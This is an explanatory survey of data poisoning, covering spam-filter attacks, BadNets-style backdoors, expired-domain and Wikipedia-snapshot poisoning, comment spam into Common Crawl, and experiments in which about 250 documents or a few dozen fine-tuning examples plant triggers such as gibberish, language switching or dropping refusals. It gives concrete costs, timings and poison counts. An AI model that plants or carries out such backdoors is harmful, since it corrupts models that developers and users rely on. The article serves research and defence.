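# Data poisoning of training data, feedback and benchmarks: how the attacks work and why they stay hidden

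## What data poisoning is and where it can enter

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning system learns from, or of the tests and votes people use to judge it, without altering the software. A spammer poisons data by sending a company strangely worded messages so that the company's spam filter will learn from them. Someone who edits web pages in the hope that a language model will later train on them is also poisoning data. The harm comes later, when the trained model sorts a message or answers a question, and by then the poisoned examples are mixed in with millions or billions of ordinary ones.

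An attacker has more ways to poison a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, than to poison a spam filter, because the model is trained in several stages on several kinds of data.

### From the crawl to the leaderboard

Training starts with a crawl, in which programs follow links across the web and save the pages they find. A curation pipeline then extracts the text and discards duplicates, low-quality pages and pages in unwanted languages. The remainder becomes the corpus for pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a language model whose developers published their training data. Its pool of cleaned text for pretraining holds 9 trillion tokens, and smaller pools of 2 trillion and 640 billion tokens serve the later phases of base training. A person reading 250 words a minute,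 day and night, would need about 50,000 years to read the first pool alone.

A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The usual example is InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, which also serves as the example in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues as AI 100-2 E2025. In supervised fine-tuning, the model first learns to imitate good answers written by people. People then compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the first model until its answers earn high scores.

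Developers test their models throughout development on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. The Olmo team, for example, built a set of benchmarks to guide its decisions during pretraining. Other evaluations use votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works on the public website Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The visitor learns which models wrote the answers only after voting. The votes feed a widely cited leaderboard.

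An attacker can therefore enter through the corpus, the feedback or the benchmark. False text in the corpus changes what the model learns to write, and false feedback changes what training rewards. A corrupted benchmark does not change the tested model, but it misleads people who choose between models, including developers who use the scores to decide how to train their next model. Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" only for attacks at the training stage, so their definition excludes benchmarks. The distinction is small in practice, though, because a leaderboard vote and a record in a preference dataset are nearly the same thing, and developers commonly turn both into scores with the same formula.

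That formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each contestant a score and derives from two scores the probability that one contestant beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the scores of A and B. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives A about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives A about 88%. In practice the votes are known, and a program searches for the scores that make those votes most probable. With two contestants and no ties, the best estimate of the gap a − b is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's. If 1,000 honest votes split evenly, the estimated gap is zero. Adding fifty forged votes for A, which the calculation treats the same as honest ones, raises the gap to ln(550/500), or about 0.095, and the model then predicts that A wins 52.4% of the time.

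Chatbot Arena ranks models by a rescaled version of these scores, which replaced its earlier Elo system. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists the method's assumptions, including an unbiased sample of comparisons, which forged votes violate. In reward modeling, the comparisons are between single answers to a prompt instead of whole models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that each answer is typically compared only once, so the data are far sparser than in an arena. A false record in preference data may therefore have no honest vote on the same pair to counter it.

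### What the attacker can reach, know and want

The NIST taxonomy describes an attacker by access, knowledge and goal. Data poisoning requires a form of access that Vassilev and colleagues call training data control, which means the attacker can insert or alter some of the training examples. Some attackers also control the labels on those examples, but the early spam attacks show that this matters less than one might expect.

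The difficulty of getting this access depends on the stage of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says that outsiders can reach pretraining by putting text on the web, but that ordinary web users cannot reach post-training. That is true where a company pays annotators and keeps their work in house, but less so where a product learns from its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Even in pretraining, the attacker controls only the first step, putting the text on a web page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted text from there into the crawl, through the filters and into a trained model's answers.

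In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings, while in a black-box attack they know almost none of this. Gray-box attacks lie in between; the attacker might know the model's design, for instance, but not the data. Researchers often assume the attacker has full knowledge so that they can study the worst case. A stranger who plants text for a future chatbot to train on is much closer to the black-box end.

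Poisoning attacks have different goals, which affect how easily they are noticed. Some attackers want to make a system worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because users lose a service they can rely on, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it. A targeted attack changes the model's output on a few chosen cases or one subject, such as the safety of a particular drug. Anyone who asks about that drug gets the false answer, but a broad benchmark may have no question about it, so the overall score hardly changes. A third kind of attack creates a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a trigger in text can be a particular word, a sentence or even a style of writing. Backdoors are harder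 to exploit than other poisoning because the trigger has to appear in both the training data and the input to the finished model.

People often confuse poisoning with two attacks that leave the model itself unchanged. In prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into the text a model is processing, which works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The attacker can do this directly, as a user, or indirectly, by hiding the instructions in an email or web page that the model will read on a user's behalf. The second attack targets chatbots that look up documents before they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. A false page in the search results can lead a sound model to give a false answer. Vassilev and colleagues classify such cases as indirect prompt injection, even where the literature calls them "knowledge base poisoning".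 In their terms, the attacker has resource control, meaning that they control what the model reads while it is in use, but they don't control the training data. Deleting the page ends a retrieval attack, whereas poison in the pretraining data has already shaped the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and removing its effect may mean training the model again from scratch.

### Spam filters and Tay

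According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first known poisoning attack came in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed, and in 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. When the training set contains equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, a word's raw score is the fraction of messages containing it that are spam.

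Their attack used emails filled with ordinary words. In the simplest version, each email contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The recipient correctly marks these messages as spam, and the filter learns to treat everyday words as signs of spam. For example, a word that occurs in 200 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in 5 of 5,000 spam messages has a raw spam score of about 0.02. After 101 attack emails containing the word, its score is 0.34, and the scores of tens of thousands of other words have risen too. With a word list from Usenet newsgroups, which also covers slang and common misspellings, an attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a white-box attack, although the dictionary version requires little more than knowing which language the victim reads.

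The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, because the attack messages were very long. When the Usenet emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined. A poison rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts documents or tokens.

The same experiments included a quieter, focused attack meant to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably use. Guessing 30% of the words was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the target emails, though the test covered only 20 targets. Nelson and colleagues then tried a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects any message that makes the filter noticeably worse at classifying a sample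 of known mail. The defence caught every dictionary-attack email and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the focused attack because the damage fell on an email that had not yet arrived and so could not be in the sample.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, brought data poisoning to public attention. Users taught it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. In their NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call it the first real-world example of poisoning and say that Tay updated itself from its conversations as they happened. Exactly what went wrong is less certain. Microsoft described a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but, as PCWorld reported at the time, did not explain how the attack worked. Many observers blamed a "repeat after me" function and believed that Tay learned the phrases it repeated. If it merely repeated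 them, those posts did not result from poisoning. The taxonomy also lists campaigns against Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, both of which kept learning from material that outsiders could send them.

### BadNets and the two conditions of a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors to the literature. It describes a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier and accepts the model if it is accurate enough on labelled images the customer has kept back. A dishonest trainer must therefore produce a model that reaches the required accuracy on those clean images but gives the attacker's chosen answer on any image containing the trigger. Researchers now measure the first condition as clean performance and the second as the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker intended.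 *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) applies both measures to language models, where clean performance may mean a task score or perplexity (how well the model predicts ordinary text) instead of accuracy.

Gu and colleagues first tested their attack on handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, added a bright pixel or small pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy and changed its label to the next digit, so that a marked 3 was labeled 4. The network trained on this mixture misread 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on clean images, and it gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of marked ones. The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training set. That share is large by later standards. In a 2025 experiment with language models, about 250 poisoned documents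 were enough.

In a test on traffic signs, the trigger was a yellow square the size of a sticky note. The poisoned network read 90.3% of stop signs marked with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned network. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, average accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who compared the network with an unpoisoned one on each type of sign might have become suspicious.

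Both conditions can hold at once because a large network has spare capacity. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a network can memorise unusual examples without getting noticeably worse on normal ones. Gu and colleagues saw this in their traffic-sign networks, where three groups of neurons responded only when the trigger was in the picture and the other neurons behaved the same with or without it.

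An average test score has almost no chance of exposing such a model. Let q be the share of test inputs that happen to contain the trigger. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on clean inputs + q × accuracy on triggered inputs

If a backdoored model is as accurate as an unpoisoned one on clean inputs, the backdoor can lower its measured accuracy by at most q, the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. The loss reaches q only if the backdoor turns every triggered answer from right to wrong. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, the loss is at most 0.001 percentage points. Chance alone moves the score of a model that answers 90% of 10,000 questions correctly by about 0.3 points, roughly 300 times that loss. About nine in ten tests of that size would not contain the trigger at all. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs by accident, as Gu and colleagues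 did when they checked that the corner of every original digit image was dark. Then q is zero, and a longer test of the same kind does not help. Someone who knows the trigger can expose the backdoor with a handful of inputs, but everyone else has to search the training data or the finished model for other traces.

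## Putting text into web-scale training sets: expired domains, Wikipedia and public comments

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could already change the training data, and studied how much damage would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an outsider could get anything into the data. They found that an outsider could do this cheaply by changing a web page either after a dataset's compilers had looked at it or just before a scheduled copy was made.

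### Expired domains

Developers use huge collections of captioned images to train models that connect pictures with words. Publishers usually release each collection as a list of links with captions, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from the original websites. Publishers rarely distribute the images themselves, which can fill hundreds of terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION-400M, with 408 million entries, and COYO-700M, with 747 million, are both released as lists of links.

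The list of links stays the same after publication, but the pictures at those links may change. Website owners lease their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and decide what its links return. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the compilers saw one picture and later users receive another. The attacker can't alter the captions or add links, but doesn't have to guess when someone will download the data, since every download after the purchase returns the new picture.

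The researchers looked up every domain in ten such datasets, checked which had expired and were for sale, and sorted them by price per image. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Older datasets had a larger share of their images on expired domains. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, the share was 6.5%, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M. COYO-700M came out during the study, and $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it on the day of its release, because its makers had spent nearly a year gathering links and some domains had expired before they finished.

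This kind of attack harms only people who download the data after the domain changes hands. To count them, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, and if at least half of its requests to the domains were for images in the dataset. By this strict measure, more than 800 downloads in six months were open to poisoning. The team's servers returned an error instead of an image, so the study poisoned nobody's data.

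To test whether swapped pictures would affect a model, Carlini and colleagues altered their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose 1,000 entries whose captions mentioned, say, apples, and replaced all the pictures with one unrelated picture. They did this for ten words, then trained a CLIP-type model, which learns to match pictures with captions. For 60% of the targets, the model gave the unrelated picture the attacker's label. In a second test, they paired harmless pictures with captions that the dataset had flagged as unsafe, and a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion then misclassified 90% of the pictures as unsafe. Each target required altering only 0.00025% of the dataset. However, the attacker had to find domains with suitable captions, for which the researchers budgeted $1,000 in total.

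They also looked for signs that someone had already tried this by searching two datasets for domains that had changed owner and begun to serve different images. They found one, and its new owner was a domain reseller who returned an advertisement for every image.

### A well-timed edit to Wikipedia

Volunteers often remove vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site published by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia. At the time of the study, the foundation copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of every month. A false statement that is on a page when the foundation copies it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor deletes it from the live site five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call adding text just before the copy is made frontrunning.

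The attacker needs to know when the software will reach a given article. A full snapshot took nearly a day, but the software went through the articles in order of their identification numbers and at a steady pace, so the previous snapshot gives a good estimate:

expected copy time = start of this snapshot + (copy time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

An article copied five hours into the last Wikipedia snapshot will be copied about five hours into the next one, so an attacker can predict when to edit it. These predictions were mostly right to within 30 minutes. The attacker must make the edit before the article is copied, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to remove it. From 18 months of edit history, the researchers found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Accounting for the risks of missing the snapshot and being reverted,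 they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles.

The 6.5% figure is more useful as the average chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. As the researchers acknowledge, rate limits and bans would stop anyone from vandalising that much of Wikipedia in a day, but an attacker who cares about one article can try again at the next snapshot. The chance was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%, mainly because software copies small editions faster and on a more predictable schedule. Models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. The researchers made no edits and calculated these numbers entirely from public records of snapshots and reversions.

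### Hashes, delays and what maintainers have done

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher adds each picture's hash to the list, and the download program discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. An attacker who buys a domain can still remove pictures from the dataset but can't replace them.

Hash checks also reject images that have changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing or compressing them. Carlini and colleagues measured this on Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded most of the usable images. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes and would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft an image that passes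 the check.

Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where the paper appeared, objected that the attack exposes no fundamental flaw because it works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection. The 1.1 million figure helps explain why, since developers who added the protection would have lost training data.

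After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets began publishing hashes. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include them. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind the LAION datasets, reports that it computed hashes in March 2023 because of the study. It later compared them with hashes of known abuse images supplied by child-protection organisations, which let it find and remove 2,236 suspect links from LAION-5B, a larger dataset, without opening any of them. But publishing hashes protects only people who check them. About three quarters of the requests in the domain study came from a single download tool, *img2dataset*. According to its PyPI page, hash checking is off by default and is offered to users who want to be "extra safe".

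A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, but people and software can still get different text from it. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) applies the split-view idea to PDFs whose on-screen text differs from the text that software extracts. Many PDF readers and chatbot services were vulnerable, and the defences the researchers tried deterred some attacks with fairly little overhead but did not stop them all.

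For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order. Vandalism took 2.5 hours to detect on average, so if the copying were spread randomly over 24 hours, about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) would escape poisoning. A more thorough option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. They estimated that this would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure helps much on rarely visited pages, or against edits that look reasonable to a human editor.

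Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before publication. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation stopped making mid-month snapshots (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). This gives an attacker fewer dates to target, but the engineers did not mention poisoning and recommended their new export files for being more stable. In April 2026 Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's data service for companies, added a "revert risk" field to its feed from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. A dataset builder could use such a field to hold back doubtful edits.

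These defences all need a trusted original or a trusted editor. Most pretraining text comes from the open web, which has neither.

### From a public comment to the corpus

Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly saves billions of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the data pool behind the Olmo 3 model, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Victoria Graf and four colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, examines an attacker who owns no websites and doesn't know which pages a developer will use. The attacker runs a program that posts comments on as many pages as possible, as spammers do.

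Most such comments will never reach a model. Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that one does with a method they call HALFLIFE, which multiplies the probabilities of three steps:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For the first step, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in the saved copies with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on the live sites to avoid spamming real people. They then ran the Olmo team's software for separating a page's main text from menus and other clutter, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

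The third step is the curation pipeline, which removes far more. Simple rules, such as those on length, repetition and blocked addresses, kept 28.8% of the pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained, leaving 5.5% overall. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference.

These filters judge whole pages, so whether a planted comment survives depends largely on the article above it. Pages with their natural comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, but survival did not improve significantly. An attacker would probably gain more by choosing better pages. For example, much of the loss comes from the language filter, and posting only on English pages should avoid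 most of it.

At a 0.13% chance per page, an attacker who wanted 250 surviving documents, roughly the number that sufficed in the 2025 backdoor experiment, would have to try about 190,000 pages (250/0.0013). That count includes pages with no comment section, so the attacker would post far fewer comments, about 6,300 (250/(0.719 × 0.055)).

The attack is also harder because the 3.4% counts every page with a comment section, including those that require an account to comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% accepted them from people without an account. If the same share holds in the first sample, an attacker who avoids creating accounts must search about 820,000 pages to place the 6,300 comments. Spam filters or moderators would then remove some of those comments, a loss the study could not observe from saved pages. The estimate also depends on the crawler returning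 to each page after the comment appears. Even so, spam software can easily post a few thousand comments, and the attack would still be feasible if moderation removed nine out of ten.

The researchers compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% and conclude that comments could affect more documents than all of Wikipedia contains. The comparison is loose because their figure is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's is a share of the finished data. An attacker would also reach 0.13% only by posting on every crawled page that has a comment section.

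### Why advertisements fail and what rewriting removes

Advertising does not seem to be a practical way to put text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can buy space on other people's websites through an automated exchange. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on saved Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that fill the slots in a browser.

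Some crawlers run scripts, so the team revisited 10,000 pages with one that does. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% held a frame from another website, which browsers keep separate from the surrounding page for security. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all topic suggestions from Google and stray code, with nothing written by advertisers. The test excluded sponsored articles and other ads that site owners place directly, which would be hard for an attacker to buy in bulk.

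After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. The researchers tested whether four types of poison survived when GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Two types taught a model to respond to a trigger by producing random characters or repeating its instructions, and only about 1% of each survived. The third type paired a trigger with harmful answers. The answers survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%, so the paraphrase broke the link that makes a backdoor work. The fourth type, claims that one company is better than another, survived in 65.3% of documents. Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against backdoors with artificial triggers but poorly against plain false statements, which read like any other sentence.

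### What the comments did to trained models

Poisoned text that reaches the corpus matters only if the model learns something from it. Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on Dolma 3 web text mixed with a small amount of poisoned text. The poisoned text praised one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of rivals, the researchers wrote 60 questions and answers that gave different reasons, such as safety or cost, and used 40 for training and 20 for testing.

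In the test, they gave the model two versions of an answer that differed only in which company came out ahead, and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference, and 100% means the model always favours the attacker's company. They then fine-tuned each model on unpoisoned chat and safety data and tested it again. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size, at three poison rates measured in tokens.

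| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
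| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

At the highest poison rate, the largest pretrained model's score rose 19 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. Fine-tuning reduced that shift to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model may be noise, because each score is based on only 60 comparisons and a hundred times more poison did not clearly increase the effect.

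The results in the table come from poison formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could easily spot. Without speaker labels, the text shifted the largest pretrained model almost as much, by 18.2 points, but the effect vanished after fine-tuning.

The lowest poison rate also had more effect on larger pretrained models, but this may reflect the amount of poisoned text they were trained on rather than greater susceptibility. The researchers trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poison rate the largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

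These amounts are well above 250 short comments. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 520,000. If a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, the attacker would need about 10,000 surviving comments, or about 260,000 posted ones, to produce the 11-point shift. The 0.1% rate would take a hundred times as many. The study shows that comments can get into a corpus and that enough of them can shift a small pretrained model, but the 190,000-page estimate applies only to backdoors, not to changing a model's opinions.

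### Limits and defences

Graf and colleagues tested one published pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. The researchers posted comments only on private copies of WordPress, the blogging software, to confirm that a comment appears in the page's saved code and in the extracted text. Spam protection on real websites could lower the first probability considerably.

Their main proposal is for developers to treat comments differently from articles, either by removing them during extraction or by filtering them separately. This would address the weakness directly, because current filters judge a comment together with the page around it. But it would also discard useful discussion, which may be most of the page on a forum. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive crawls of a page and examine new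 text in its comments more closely.

Website owners can require accounts, limit how fast a visitor can post, and moderate repetitive comments. WordPress ran on 85% of the pages with comments, and its default settings allowed anonymous comments in the researchers' test, so changing those defaults could close many of these pages to anonymous comments at once. Developers of models for less widely spoken languages have more reason to act themselves, because those languages have less text and an attacker needs fewer comments to make up a noticeable share of it.

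## The 250-document experiment: number of poisoned documents against share of the data

The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained 72 language models to find out whether an attacker has to supply a certain share of the training data or only a certain number of documents.

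Earlier pretraining experiments had expressed the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by supplying 0.1% of the data. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally give larger models more. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. If an attack depends on the share of poisoned data, the attacker needs more documents as training sets grow, but if it depends on the number of documents, a larger corpus gives the attacker more places to put the same few.

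### A harmless backdoor in 72 models

Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. Each poisoned document starts with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continues with the trigger and ends with 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. A model that learns to predict such documents learns that random tokens follow the trigger. They chose this backdoor partly because researchers can measure gibberish during pretraining. To reliably test a backdoor that inserts flaws into computer code, researchers must first train the model further to write code.

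The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which earlier research found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and did every run three times with different random seeds.

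To detect gibberish, they measured the perplexity of the text each model wrote:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token it produced. A model that chooses evenly among 50 tokens at every step has a perplexity of 50. Coherent text has a low perplexity because a few continuations are usually much more likely than the rest. The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the outputs. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was visibly degraded at that point.

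The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but failed at every size with 100. With 250, the average increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The table shows the small share of the data that the 250 documents made up in five of the corpora.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Training tokens per poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million (half the usual data) | 6 billion | 0.007% | 24 million |
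| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion |

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest corpus, which had 260 billion tokens. That is 416,000 tokens, or about 1,700 per document, close to the average of 1,680 that the researchers give. In the smallest corpus, the same documents made up a share 43 times as large.

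Someone who read a random sample of the corpus would almost certainly miss the 250 poisoned documents. If every document in the largest corpus were as long as the poisoned ones, a random sample of 10,000 documents would have a 1.6% chance of including a poisoned one.

Anthropic's training charts show that the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to write gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the corpus contained 250 or 500, which helps explain why 100 were too few. The 600-million-parameter model needed roughly 150 to 250, and with 250 in the corpus, its final perplexity increase was about half that of the larger models. With 500, the backdoor appeared earlier in training and the smallest model's perplexity increase matched that of the others, but the backdoor was not clearly stronger in the larger models.

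### Switching languages

Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining. They took a 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its training and continued training it on data that included some documents in which English text changed to German after a trigger. This backdoor is subtler than one that produces gibberish because the model still has to write sensible sentences. The researchers varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

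The researchers also varied how much clean text came before the poison, starting from copies of the model saved a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end. All three learned the backdoor from four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, even though the last had already trained on four times as much clean text as the first. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, so this test doesn't show that 250 would be enough to make a model switch languages.

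The poison was less efficient when the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a batch provides only one update however many poisoned examples it contains.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they tried too few mixtures to identify a pattern. The poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, so those tests gave little sign of the backdoor.

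### Fine-tuning on a fixed number of examples

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples:

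attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

With no poison, the exponent is −1 and the success rate is close to zero. Each poisoned example moves the exponent towards zero and the success rate towards 86%. If n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker needs between three and four extra poisoned examples to keep the same success rate (ln(5/3)/−ln(0.86) ≈ 3.4). The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

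The researchers repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The number needed stays nearly constant as clean data grows, but it depends on the behaviour the attacker wants and the training settings.

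The order of the data also matters. When the researchers trained Llama on all the poison first and then on 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor almost disappeared. The same amount of clean data did little to prevent the attack when they mixed the poison evenly through it.

### Why the number might matter more than the share

One possible explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it teaches the model little about what should follow the trigger. Another billion clean tokens therefore do little to counteract the poison. By contrast, every accurate page about a common drug helps counteract a false statement about it, so the false statement's share of the data should matter more.

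This remains a hypothesis, because Souly and colleagues did not test it directly by adding clean documents in which normal text follows the trigger. It also can't be the whole explanation, because clean training without the trigger did eventually weaken the backdoor. Updates that improve a model's predictions of ordinary text also change weights the backdoor depends on.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives some indirect support to the idea that the share of poisoned data matters when clean and poisoned text compete to shape the same behaviour. The researchers studied general damage instead of a backdoor. They corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage was approximately C × ε^a, where ε is the poison rate and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training.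 Under this formula, adding clean data to a fixed amount of poison reduces the damage.

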